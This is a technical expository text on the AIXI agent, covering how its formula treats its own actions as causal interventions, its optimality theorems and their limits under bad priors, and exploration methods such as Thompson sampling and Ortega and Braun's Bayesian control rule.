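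An example with two environments shows the effect. In environment A, action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and action 0 gives it with probability 0.1. In environment B, the probabilities are reversed. The agent starts with equal weights and chooses action 1. This choice leaves the odds even, because neither environment assigns a probability to the agent's actions. If the agent then receives the reward, it multiplies A's weight by 0.9 and B's by 0.1, so A's posterior is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If it next tries action 0 and receives no reward, the odds in favor of A increase by another factor of nine, and A's posterior rises to 81/82, or about 0.99.

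The same example shows how much the alternation in AIXI's formula raises expected reward. An agent with two steps to live that must choose both actions in advance can expect a reward of 0.5 from each, or 1 in total. AIXI's formula lets the agent respond to the first percept. If action 1 yields a reward, the agent repeats it, and the probability of a second reward is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If action 1 yields no reward, the agent switches to action 0, which has the same probability of yielding one. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.82 = 1.32. Because the agent plans to learn from the first percept, the value of its first action is higher even before that percept arrives.

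AIXI therefore avoids Spohn and Levi's objection to assigning probabilities to one's own acts, but it still predicts the results of every act, including those it will never perform. Its formula has the same form as Skyrms's version of CDT. Environments take the place of K, the facts that the agent cannot influence, and their weights are the same whichever action the agent considers. Stern's spurious correlation, in which choosing an option raises the probability of a model that made the choice likely, cannot arise because AIXI's models do not predict its actions.

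The missing factor also simplifies the mathematics of learning. Hutter adapts Solomonoff's convergence proof to AIXI's mixture and remarks that the actions are "pure spectators" in it. The proof bounds the expected squared difference between the mixture's predictions and those of the true environment, summed over all steps. The bound depends on the length of the shortest program for that environment. It has no term for the complexity of the agent's behaviour, because the agent doesn't have to learn to predict its own actions, however erratic they are.

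### When this is the same as intervening

Ignoring the probability of an action gives the same answer as intervening on it under a condition that follows from the history's probability. Suppose the true environment is ν with probability w_ν, and a policy π produces each action from the visible history. Then

P(ν, a₁e₁…aₜeₜ) = w_ν × (π(a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · …) × (ν(e₁ | a₁) · ν(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …)

Conditioning on the history means dividing this expression by its sum over all environments. The policy's factors are the same for every ν, so they cancel from the numerator and denominator, leaving AIXI's posterior.

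The same cancellation works at the moment when the agent has chosen aₜ but has not yet seen eₜ:

P(ν | history, aₜ) = P(ν | history)

Intervening on aₜ would delete the factor π(aₜ | history), which has just cancelled anyway. Hence

P(eₜ | history, aₜ) = P(eₜ | history, do(aₜ))

Deleting all the policy's factors and summing over ν gives ξ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ). AIXI's mixture is therefore the distribution of percepts when something outside the environment sets all the actions.

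All this requires that the action depend on the environment only through the visible history. The agent may still toss private coins, and it need not know its own policy. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) consider a prior over pairs of a policy and an environment, where each pair's weight is the product of the policy's weight and the environment's weight. The policy part factors out, and the percept predictions match those of AIXI's mixture up to a constant factor. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be always taking action 1 or choosing by a fair coin toss. Once it takes action 1, the probability that it always does so rises from 1/2 to 2/3, while the probability of environment A stays at 1/2.

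Hutter's machine model of the agent guarantees the condition. The agent and the environment are two Turing machines, abstract computers that read and write symbols on tapes. They share one tape for actions and another for percepts. In each cycle the agent writes an action, the environment reads it and writes a percept, and the agent reads the percept. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot access, so the environment can influence the agent's actions only through the percepts. Wyeth and Hutter compare the agent to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't suppose that the game is simulating them.

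The cancellation fails if a hidden state also drives the action. Suppose that something in environment A pushes the agent towards action 1, so that it takes this action with probability 0.8, and that something in B reduces the probability to 0.2. The history contains no trace of either influence. The policy's factor now differs between the environments, and someone who knew about the influence would calculate as follows:

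P(A | action 1) = 0.8

P(pays | action 1) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

P(pays | do(action 1)) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

AIXI's rule gives A a probability of 0.5, which a causal decision theorist would accept for choosing an action. But once the hidden state has caused the agent to take action 1, that action is evidence for A. After the reward arrives, the informed observer gives A a probability of 36/37, or about 0.97, while AIXI's rule gives 0.9.

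Repetition makes the problem worse. If each round has its own hidden state, A or B with equal probability, that biases the action in the same way, the agent will find that action 1 is rewarded in 74% of the rounds in which it takes it. One of AIXI's hypotheses is an environment in which action 1 is rewarded with probability 0.74, and the posterior will come to favour that environment or one very like it. The agent then predicts well for as long as the hidden states keep biasing its actions, but it overestimates the effect of action 1. If it took action 1 in every round regardless of the hidden state, it would be rewarded only half the time.

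In AIXI as Hutter defines it, a hidden condition cannot affect both an action and its reward except through the history, because the formula computes each action from the history alone. It could do so in a physical machine running something like AIXI if the condition that affected the rewards also caused a fault in the motors. A predictor who had read the machine's program could create a similar dependence between actions and rewards without affecting the motors.

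### Whether AIXI has a causal notion

AIXI can be read as having no notion of causation. Its formula contains sums, maxima, rewards and program lengths, but no causal variables or arrows. Hutter presents the environment as only the conditional probability of the agent's inputs given its outputs, and adds that most, if not all, environments are of this type. On this reading, causal language is an interpretation added to a theory that works without it.

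On the other reading, treating actions as inputs is already causal. Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI's mixture "explicitly causal", although they classify the agent as a dualist. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) applies the rule that actions are "interventions, not evidence" even to hypotheses that also predict the actions.

The reading on which AIXI has built-in causal structure fits the derivation better. The mixture gives the probability of percepts under do(actions), and the do-operator needs a causal graph, so AIXI must have one in some form. The arrangement of the tapes is that graph. Arrows run into each percept from the environment and from everything earlier in the history, including the latest action. Arrows run into each action only from the history. AIXI learns how strong the effects of its actions are, but the directions of the arrows are fixed in advance.

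AIXI's designer decides which signals count as actions. Suppose an engineer records the measured position of a robot's arm as its action, instead of the command sent to the motor. Wind can then change the recorded action by moving the arm, and if the same wind affects the rewards, the agent will mistake the wind's effects for its own. Nothing in AIXI's formula could detect the mistake. The designer therefore has to think causally before connecting the wires, just as the student in Savage's framework had to before writing the table of states. Hutter's remark about most environments is true in the sense that one can nearly always write down the probabilities of percepts given actions, but whether those probabilities describe the effects of the actions depends on which signals the designer chose as actions.

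The assumption covers only the effects of the agent's own actions and does not directly specify which other things in the world cause which. Suppose that, in the barometer example, storms depend only on low pressure. For the two factorizations, one program simulates a world in which the pressure moves the mercury, and another simulates the reverse. If the agent can only watch, both programs give the same probabilities of percepts for every sequence of actions. They therefore represent the same chronological semimeasure, and AIXI's decisions cannot depend on which is right.

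If the agent can push the mercury down, the two programs make different predictions: after a push, the first gives a storm a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.69. Ten pushes followed by only two storms would favour the first program by a factor of more than 150. AIXI can therefore discover causal relations between other things in the world to the extent that some available action would reveal them.

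Even then, the result is a separate prediction for each action, not a general statement about mercury and pressure. The format doesn't represent pushing the mercury by hand and pulling it with a pump as two interventions on the same variable. A program that simulates the air and the instrument would predict both results correctly, and it may well be shorter than one that lists the effect of each action separately. Programs with high weight may thus contain much causal structure that doesn't appear in AIXI's formula. The format also doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently in the past, since two models can give the same probabilities of percepts given actions but different answers to that question.

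An agent that could push a barometer's mercury but never has must rely on its prior to predict the result, and that prediction depends largely on the lengths of programs. Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, points out that his convergence result covers only the actions and percepts that occur. AIXI's formula, however, compares futures that follow from many different actions, most of which the agent will never take. An agent that has learned to predict well from reading the barometer may still predict badly what would happen if it pushed the mercury.

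### A prior that uses planned actions

The probability that AIXI's mixture assigns to the next percept also does not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards, because a chronological semimeasure excludes any dependence on later actions.

Hutter's 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* includes an alternative prior that seems to relax this. Wyeth and Hutter write that this prior, combined with the iterative value function, can be viewed as an attempt to update on intended actions in advance. Leike and Hutter define that function as the expected reward over whole sequences of future percepts, with the policy supplying the actions. Updating on its plans would be a natural extension for an agent that treats its choices as evidence. If taking action 1 indicates environment A, then so does a settled intention to take action 1 at each of the next ten steps, and the agent could use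 that evidence to predict the next percept.

But Wyeth and Hutter report in a note, as an unpublished result without a proof, that the alternative prior doesn't meet the conditions for a chronological semimeasure. In their paper the condition is the inequality given above, which says that the values of a history's possible continuations after a given action can't add up to more than the value of the history itself. Hutter stresses in his original paper that this matters because it keeps the one-step probabilities from exceeding one. If a function gave the history so far a value of 0.5, and gave its continuations after action 1 a total of 0.6, the "probabilities" of the next percept would add up to 1.2. The agent might then prefer action 1 to an equally good alternative only because its total was larger.

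## What AIXI's optimality results assume about actions, from 2000

An agent can predict its percepts well and still collect little reward, so AIXI needs separate theorems about how well it acts. Hutter, in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002), proved the main ones. They concern the value V(π, ν), which is the total reward that policy π can expect in environment ν. In the mixture ξ, a policy's value is the weighted average of its values in the separate environments:

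V(π, ξ) = Σ_ν w_ν · V(π, ν)

All of these results depend on a causal assumption in this equation. The weights are the same for every policy, so choosing a policy gives the agent no evidence about which environment it is in. Each environment also responds only to the agent's actions, not to the policy that produced them. If a hidden state influenced the choice of policy, an evidential decision theorist would replace w_ν with P(ν | π). Hutter's proofs would then fail, because they compare two policies under the same weights.

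### Four kinds of optimality

AIXI is Bayes-optimal, which means that no policy has a higher value in ξ. This is true by definition. Bayes-optimality guarantees a good average over environments, but not a good result in the real one.

A policy is Pareto optimal in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI has this property. AIXI maximizes a weighted average of performance across the environments, so no policy can have a higher average. Because every weight is positive, a policy that did at least as well everywhere and better somewhere would have a higher average, so no such policy exists.

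Pareto optimality makes a strong assumption about actions, as Newcomb's problem shows. In a class of two environments, one with the million in the opaque box and one without, taking one box is not Pareto optimal, because taking both pays more in each environment. This is the dominance argument for two-boxing, and someone who treats the choice as evidence of what the box contains will reject both the argument and the criterion.

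Hutter also proves a stronger version, "balanced" Pareto optimality, in which a rival's weighted gains over AIXI can't exceed its weighted losses. If a rival does worse than AIXI in only one environment, by 0.001, it can gain at most about 1 in an environment whose program is ten bits longer, because that environment's weight is about a thousand times smaller.

The self-optimizing theorem comes closer to a guarantee about the real environment. A policy is self-optimizing if its average reward per step approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Its loss is how far it falls short of that agent. Hutter shows that if any policy is self-optimizing in every environment of a class, the Bayes-optimal policy for that class is too. AIXI's weighted average loss across the environments can't be larger than the self-optimizing policy's, and the true environment μ adds w_μ times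 AIXI's loss there to AIXI's average. So if the self-optimizing policy loses a millionth of a point per step on average and μ has a weight of one in a thousand, AIXI loses at most a thousandth of a point per step in μ.

The theorem applies to bandits, and more generally to ergodic Markov decision processes. In these, the next observation depends only on the latest observation and action, and some policy keeps returning to every observation, so the agent can recover from early mistakes. The theorem does not apply to a pair of environments from Hutter's 2005 book. In one, taking action 1 first leads to maximal reward forever, and taking action 2 first leads to no reward forever. In the other, the actions are swapped. No policy does well in both. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that the theorem does not cover AIXI in full generality, because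 AIXI's environment class contains both.

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Hutter turned V(π, ξ) into a measure of intelligence. An agent's score is its average reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score because it maximizes the same quantity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights. The measure has the same causal limits as AIXI, since none of its environments can inspect the agent's program.

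### Deriving the agent from axioms

One could instead start from principles of rational preference, as Savage did. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, consider an agent that must accept or reject "contracts". A contract lists a gain or loss for each possible event. They propose four axioms:

- The agent finds every contract acceptable, rejectable or both.
- It finds a contract acceptable exactly when it finds the opposite contract, with gains and losses swapped, rejectable.
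- Sums and positive multiples of acceptable contracts are acceptable.
- A contract that cannot lose is acceptable, and one that loses whatever happens is not.

These assumptions imply that the agent acts as if it had a unique set of probabilities, accepting contracts with a positive expected value and rejecting those with a negative one. Suppose a contract costs the agent 1 if the lamp is dark and pays x if it is lit. An agent that accepts when x is above 1/3 and refuses when x is below 1/3 must be giving "lit" a probability of 0.75, since 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 × 1. To get ordinary probabilities when there are infinitely many events, Sunehag and Hutter also require the agent's decision about an infinite contract to agree with its decisions about sufficiently long finite parts of it.

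None of the axioms refers to causes, because at this stage the agent is betting on events it cannot affect. Sunehag and Hutter then define a choice between two actions as a choice between the two environments that result from them. The axioms yield one set of probabilities for each action, but they don't determine whether these are P(e | a) or P(e | do(a)). In Cheryl's case, for example, the evidential and the causal probabilities of a migraine both satisfy the axioms.

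Sunehag and Hutter's derivation of AIXI depends on the causal assumption. They treat a policy as a contract that pays V(π, ν) if ν is the real environment. The axioms then give each environment a weight, and the rational agent maximizes the weighted sum of payoffs, which is AIXI's rule. The environments therefore serve as Savage's states, and their weights stay the same whichever policy the agent picks. As in the exam example, before writing down the contracts, someone has to judge that the choice neither affects the states nor provides evidence about them. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise notes that Sunehag and Hutter take the environment and the rewards as given and ask only which agents are rational.

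In *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2015) keep this picture of the environment but offer two versions of the axioms. The strict version allows only Bayesian agents and suits an agent that can plan its whole life in advance. The looser version also allows optimistic agents, which judge an option by the best result their hypotheses allow. Suppose one option returns between 0.7 and 0.8 and another between 0.2 and 0.85. A Bayesian with uniform beliefs takes the first, because its average is 0.75, compared with 0.525 for the second. An optimist may try the second to see whether it returns as much as 0.85, and Sunehag and Hutter argue that this is reasonable at the start of a long sequence of choices.

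### The lever that the agent never pulls

AIXI learns to predict correctly how much reward its own policy will bring, but in general not how much it would get from actions it doesn't take. An observation changes the relative weights of two environments only if they differ in what follows the action the agent took. If they differ only in what follows actions the agent never takes, their relative weights never change, however much experience it gathers.

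Consider a machine with two levers. The left one pays 0.5 every time, and the agent knows this. The right one pays either 1 every time or nothing, and the agent gives the favourable hypothesis a prior probability of 0.05. It discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. With values scaled so that a constant reward of 0.5 is worth 0.5, pulling the left lever forever is worth 0.5. Pulling the right lever once and then keeping to the better of the two is worth

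0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5) = 0.4775

The agent therefore pulls the left lever. It learns nothing about the right lever from the reward of 0.5, so at the next step it repeats the same calculation and makes the same choice. If the right lever gives a reward of 1, the agent will receive half the available reward forever. Its estimate of P(reward of 1 | do(right)) will stay at 0.05, when the true value is 1, even though all its predictions about the left lever are correct.

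Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, point out that a Bayesian agent can fail in this way even when it considers a finite class of deterministic environments and gives each one, including the true one, positive weight. The lever example has only two environments.

This is consistent with the self-optimizing theorem, which covers bandits. The theorem requires a discounting agent to look further ahead as time passes, and an agent with a fixed discount factor doesn't. With a factor of 0.95 instead of 0.9, trying the right lever once is worth 0.50125, and the agent tries it. An agent that became steadily more patient would eventually pull the right lever, however small its prior probability was.

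AIXI can have the same problem in its full class of environments. Hutter had conjectured that AIXI's average performance over time would approach the optimum in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, which attributes the new difficulty to AIXI acting, while Solomonoff's predictor only watches. The key step was to show that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

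### Bad priors

Solomonoff induction depends only slightly on the choice of universal computer. A different computer changes program lengths, but when the data follow a deterministic computable rule, it changes the bound on the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI has no comparable guarantee. They constructed priors that make AIXI behave very badly even though they give positive weight to every environment in its class.

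Their "dogmatic" prior can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy π, such as doing nothing. It puts most of the weight on an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure. In the mixture

½ × (punishing environment) + ε/2 × ξ

the punishing environment has a share of 1/(1 + ε), or about 0.99 when ε is 0.01. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, departing from π is then worth at most 0.0099. AIXI will keep following π as long as it expects this to be worth more than 0.01. The punishing environment and ξ give identical predictions along π, so their weights never change. In a task where the agent must predict bits, a policy that gets only every third bit right earns an average of 1/3. With the matching dogmatic prior, AIXI will stick to this policy, although guessing at random would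 earn 1/2.

Leike and Hutter's "indifference" prior applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime. It comes from a computer that secretly flips some of the agent's actions before the environment receives them. The prior gives every pattern of flips equal weight. Each program may still simulate a lamp with a working button, but in the mixture, pressing and waiting lead to the same percepts with the same probabilities. Experience doesn't help the agent predict what its next action will do, because each step has its own flip. AIXI's formalism always allows actions to have effects, but under this prior the agent expects its own to have none, so every policy is optimal.

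"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" also shows that Pareto optimality is trivial in the class of all computable environments, because every policy is Pareto optimal there, including one that takes a single box in Newcomb's problem. If a rival beats a policy π in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that reproduces this history and then gives maximal reward forever if the agent takes π's action, and no reward otherwise. The rival does worse than π in that environment, so it cannot dominate π.

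The intelligence measure depends heavily on the choice of computer, which determines the prior over environments. An environment can punish AIXI's first action forever and reward any other first action forever. If a new prior gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, while agents that start with a different action score close to 1. For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some choice of computer gives that policy a nearly maximal intelligence score.

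Leike and Hutter accept the objection that these computers are unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to allow only computers that can imitate a standard computer, and be imitated by it, using short programs. This excludes fewer computers than one would hope. With ε at 0.01, the computer behind the dogmatic prior needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard computer's programs. In the other direction, the imitating program consists mainly of descriptions of the standard computer and the policy π, which may be very simple. The proposal also leaves open which computer should be the standard.

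### Agents that explore

Leike and Hutter trace these failures to a lack of exploration. A discounting Bayesian agent must start collecting reward before it knows much, so it relies on its prior, and its early choices can keep it from learning that the prior was wrong. Any remedy has to make the agent try actions that look bad.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) had already examined how close to optimal such an agent can become. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if its value approaches the best possible value in every environment of the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if this holds on average over time, which allows it to keep making mistakes at a decreasing rate. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments, at least with a computable discount function.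 In their example, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives none, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop making long runs of "down". But in a second environment, which this agent cannot distinguish from the first, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1, and the agent never finds it.

Randomness helps an agent explore. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses an agent that draws one environment at random according to its posterior weights, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. In the two-lever example, each draw gives this agent a 5% chance of acting as if the right lever pays 1. After a hundred draws, the probability that it still hasn't tried the right lever is about 0.006, and a single pull shows whether that lever pays 1.

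Their main theorem is that the expected gap between this agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero in every environment of the class, whatever positive weights the prior assigns. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) partly explains why. Some environments in the class predict less reward than is available, and the agent learns that they are wrong when it earns more than they predict. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes and its discounting is suitable, the reward it loses per step compared with the best policy also goes to zero.

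Thompson sampling can sacrifice a lot of reward, however. Suppose one lever reliably gives a reward of 0.99, exactly one of a thousand others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Leike and colleagues calculate that the agent will try about half of the other levers before it finds the best one. A Bayes-optimal agent with a discount factor of 0.9 keeps pulling the 0.99 lever and gets a higher expected discounted reward. With Thompson sampling, the agent also doesn't learn what all its actions do, since it tries only actions that would be optimal in some environment it considers possible. If it is sure that a lever is bad but doesn't know how bad, it may never find out.

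BayesExp, an agent that Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, does learn the effects of actions it has no other reason to take. In some phases, it ignores reward and maximizes the information it expects to gain. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its planning horizon grows slowly enough. But to explore this thoroughly, it must take actions that it knows are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. *Exploration Potential* (2016) proposes a measure of exploration that takes rewards into account, and a criterion based on it is necessary and sufficient for asymptotic optimality.

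*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent called Inq that achieves strong asymptotic optimality if the environment is computable and the agent's planning horizon is bounded. No computable agent can do this in all computable environments. An agent that destroys itself at the first step and gets zero reward from then on can still be strongly asymptotically optimal, because it is doing as well as it still can. Leike and colleagues add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case there is treasure inside.

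### How recent texts describe AIXI

Some recent papers still repeat the older claims. *Quantum AIXI* (2025) describes AIXI as Pareto-optimal and self-optimising in Hutter's sense, but in the universal class Pareto optimality is trivial and self-optimisation is unattainable. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) says the theory shows that AIXI eventually behaves optimally whenever the true environment has a positive prior probability. The two-lever example is a counterexample to that reasoning, and Orseau's result shows that the claim is false for AIXI itself.

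Other papers describe AIXI's optimality more carefully. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* lists the same two properties but adds that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever acting optimally, and that exploration such as Thompson sampling alleviates the problem. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the most defensible short statement of what AIXI achieves, which is that it maximizes expected reward under the universal distribution. It also warns that objective guarantees are difficult to prove for agents this general. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls universal AI theoretically well understood, which is fair if one counts the negative results.

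Recent guarantees tend to be for agents other than AIXI. Kim and Lee prove that their agent AIQI comes within a chosen margin ε of optimal performance in the long run. AIQI applies universal induction directly to the rewards that follow its actions, without a model of the environment. The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's prior gives positive weight to the process that generates the data.

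### Which failures a causal graph would repair

A causal graph would not help the agent at the two levers. It already treats pulling the right lever as an intervention, but it has the wrong probability for the result. Knowing that both levers draw on the same supply of coins would help, but AIXI can already represent that fact about the machine as a program. Similarly, the dogmatic prior's hypothesis that departing from π causes permanent punishment is causal but false, and the agent could discover that it is false only by departing from π. Both failures come from the prior and too little exploration. But in the pair of environments where the first action settles everything, no prior and no amount of exploration would make an agent safe in both.

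Missing causal structure does cause the earlier failure, in which a hidden state influences both the agent's action and its reward, so that the agent overestimates the action's effect. More exploration doesn't fix this if the hidden state also influences the exploratory actions, because the agent collects more of the same misleading data.

The agent needs either to know about the influence or to have a source of randomness that the hidden state can't affect. The proof for Thompson sampling relies on the second. When the agent draws an environment at random, Leike and colleagues "assume that this sampling is independent of everything else". The agent's history of actions and percepts can't guarantee this independence.

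## Treating one's own actions as interventions, 2008 to 2026

AIXI can ignore the probability of its own actions because none of its hypotheses predicts them. Ortega and Braun (2010), in *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting*, studied agents whose hypotheses do predict them, which Hutter had listed as an open problem in his book on AIXI. They did so because a designer often knows a good policy for each environment an agent might face, but can't compute the best policy for an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in. The number of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, and with two possible actions and two possible percepts per step, it reaches about a million after ten steps.

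Ortega and Braun therefore pair each environment with an expert, meaning a policy that suits that environment. One pair might consist of a slot machine whose third lever pays best and an expert who pulls the third lever. The agent starts with a prior over the pairs and has to find out which expert to follow. Each pair gives probabilities for actions as well as percepts, so the agent now has a joint model. Conditioning on the history gives pair m a weight proportional to

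P(m) × (P(a₁ | m) · P(a₂ | m, a₁e₁) · …) × (P(e₁ | m, a₁) · P(e₂ | m, a₁e₁a₂) · …)

The first bracket contains the expert's probabilities for the actions. The corresponding factor in AIXI's posterior cancels because it is the same for every environment, but this bracket does not cancel because the experts have different policies.

### A choice that confirms itself

Take again the two equally likely worlds A and B, where action 1 pays with probability 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, and action 0 the reverse. Each world now has an expert who is good but not perfect, and takes the better action with probability 0.9. An agent that doesn't know which world it is in copies the experts by drawing an action from the mixture, which gives each action a probability of 0.5. Say it draws action 1. If it conditions on this, it gets

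P(A | action 1) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

P(pays | action 1) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

Before the draw, the agent had no reason to put the probability of success above 0.5 for either action. If it had drawn action 0, it would have become equally confident of world B and would again expect success with probability 0.82. The only thing that has happened is a draw from the agent's own random number generator. In the same two worlds, AIXI has to receive a reward for action 1 before its estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.82. An agent that treats the draw as an intervention keeps the probability of each world at 0.5, and its estimate of success also stays at 0.5.

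Here the agent's action is not evidence about the world, because nothing about the world reaches the agent before it acts. In the earlier case the action was evidence, because a hidden state pushed the agent towards action 1. The probability of 0.9 describes an expert who knows the world, so the joint model is accurate for the expert's transcripts but wrong for the agent's.

An evidential decision theorist can accept the correction, because conditioning on everything they know, including that they drew the action without any information about the world, also gives 0.5. Ortega and Braun go further and call inference from one's own actions logically inconsistent, citing Nozick's paper on Newcomb's problem. Their argument supports only the narrower claim that an agent must not use an expert's action probabilities as if they were its own.

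The error also distorts what the agent learns from results. Suppose the world is B, and action 1 brings no reward. An agent that treats the action as an intervention lowers the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.1. An agent that conditions on the action multiplies A's weight by 0.9 for the action and 0.1 for the missing reward, and B's weight by 0.1 and 0.9. The products are equal, so its probability of A returns to 0.5.

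An agent that conditions on its own actions can settle permanently on the wrong world when actions differ more between the experts than percepts do between the worlds. Ortega and Braun simulated such a case in *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions*. Each expert takes its preferred action 90% of the time, but the percepts favour the true world by only 60 to 40, whatever the agent does. Once a conditioning agent follows one of the experts, each of its actions adds an average of about 2.5 bits of evidence for that expert, where one bit doubles the odds on a hypothesis. Each percept adds only about 0.12 bits for the true world. Over a thousand runs, some of the conditioning agents ended up behaving like the right expert and others like the wrong one. The agents that treated their actions as interventions always ended up behaving like the right expert, but took roughly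 ten times as long to settle.

### The Bayesian control rule

Ortega and Braun derive the correct update from a single aim, which is that the agent should behave as much as possible like the expert for the world it is really in. They measure the distance between an expert P and an agent Q by relative entropy:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log₂(P(x) / Q(x))

This distance is the average number of extra bits needed to record the expert's behaviour with a code that is ideal for the agent's. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same. If the expert takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and the agent takes it with probability 0.5, the distance is 0.53 bits.

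The designer adds up this distance over all steps, for actions and percepts alike, and averages it over possible histories and over the pairs. The agent is whichever Q makes the total smallest. For an action a after a history h, the only part of the total that depends on Q is

−Σₘ P(m) · P(h | m) · Σₐ P(a | m, h) · log₂ Q(a | h)

A sum of this form is smallest when Q(a | h) is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities P(a | m, h), with weights proportional to P(m) · P(h | m). So the result depends on how one calculates P(h | m), the probability of the history h under pair m.

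One option is the probability that expert m, acting in its own world, would produce h. This yields the agent that conditions on its own actions. But the expert did not choose the actions in h; the agent did. Ortega and Braun therefore treat them as interventions, which sets each action's factor to 1 and leaves only the percept probabilities. The solution is what they call the Bayesian control rule:

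Q(a | h) = Σₘ v(m | h) · P(a | m, h)

v(m | h, a, e) = v(m | h) · P(e | m, h, a) / Σₖ v(k | h) · P(e | k, h, a)

To act, the agent draws a pair m according to the weights v and takes the action that pair's expert would take. It changes the weights only when a percept arrives. In the two-world example, after action 1 has failed once, the weights are 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. The agent takes action 1 again with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, whereas the conditioning agent would take it with probability 0.5.

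The weights follow the same update as AIXI's posterior, but the agent chooses its actions differently. AIXI averages over environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. The control rule picks an environment at random and takes the best action for that environment. *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference* (Ortega and Braun, 2013) illustrates the difference with a bet on a coin that has two heads with probability 0.6 and two tails with probability 0.4. A correct guess wins a dollar. AIXI would guess heads, with expected winnings of 60 cents. The control rule guesses heads 60% of the time, so its expected winnings are 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 cents.

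When every expert is the optimal policy for its environment, the control rule is Thompson sampling with a new draw at each step. On slot machines with ten levers, it did as well in the long run as Gittins indices, the optimal method for bandits with discounted rewards, but earned less at the start. Computing the indices took several hours, a step the control rule did not need.

However, frequent redrawing can make learning much slower. Ortega and Braun describe two worlds, one that gives a reward only after k consecutive presses of button A and one that requires k consecutive presses of button B. A wrong press sends the agent back to the beginning. A Bayes-optimal planner presses one button k times and has then identified which world it is in. The control rule mixes the two buttons at random until it produces a long enough run, which takes about 2ᵏ presses, or roughly a million when k is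 20. Keeping each draw for k steps solves this particular problem.

Ortega and Braun prove that the agent's behaviour converges to the right expert's if the number of pairs is finite and two other conditions hold. The first resembles ergodicity and limits how much the strength of the evidence can vary between runs. The second, consistency, requires that if two environments look the same to an agent that follows the right expert, their experts eventually behave the same way. Otherwise the experts could disagree about what to do even though every percept fitted both environments.

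The pairs can also differ in their causal structure. In the 2013 paper, a device has a green bulb and a red bulb that tend to match, and the agent can switch either one. Either the green bulb controls the red one or the red controls the green. The controlling bulb is on half the time, and the other matches it with probability 3/4. Seeing both bulbs lit leaves the odds even. But if the agent switches the green bulb on, the red one lights up with probability 3/4 if green controls red and 1/2 if red controls green. Seeing it light up therefore raises the probability that green controls red to 0.6. The agent can learn this even if the designer doesn't know how the bulbs affect each other, but it has to know which events it caused. It would have learned nothing if it had treated the green light as something it merely saw.

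### When conditioning and intervening agree

Ortega and Braun acknowledge, as an objection to their own argument, that almost all adaptive control methods condition on actions without error. They answer that these methods choose a policy before the interaction starts. An expected-utility maximizer selects a policy and from then on gives it a probability of 1. Conditioning on something already certain changes nothing, so it gives the same result as intervening. Conditioning can cause an error only when an agent is still uncertain about its policy as it starts to act, and treats its own actions as evidence about which policy is right. AIXI maximizes expected reward over whole policies, so it never starts to act with this uncertainty.

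According to the 2013 paper, for the two updates to coincide, the agent must issue its actions deterministically from a unique policy, which may depend on the history. Every action then has probability 1 under every hypothesis and drops out of the calculation. The policy must be unique because, if each expert is deterministic but they disagree, a single action rules out every expert that would have acted differently, and the error is as large as it can be.

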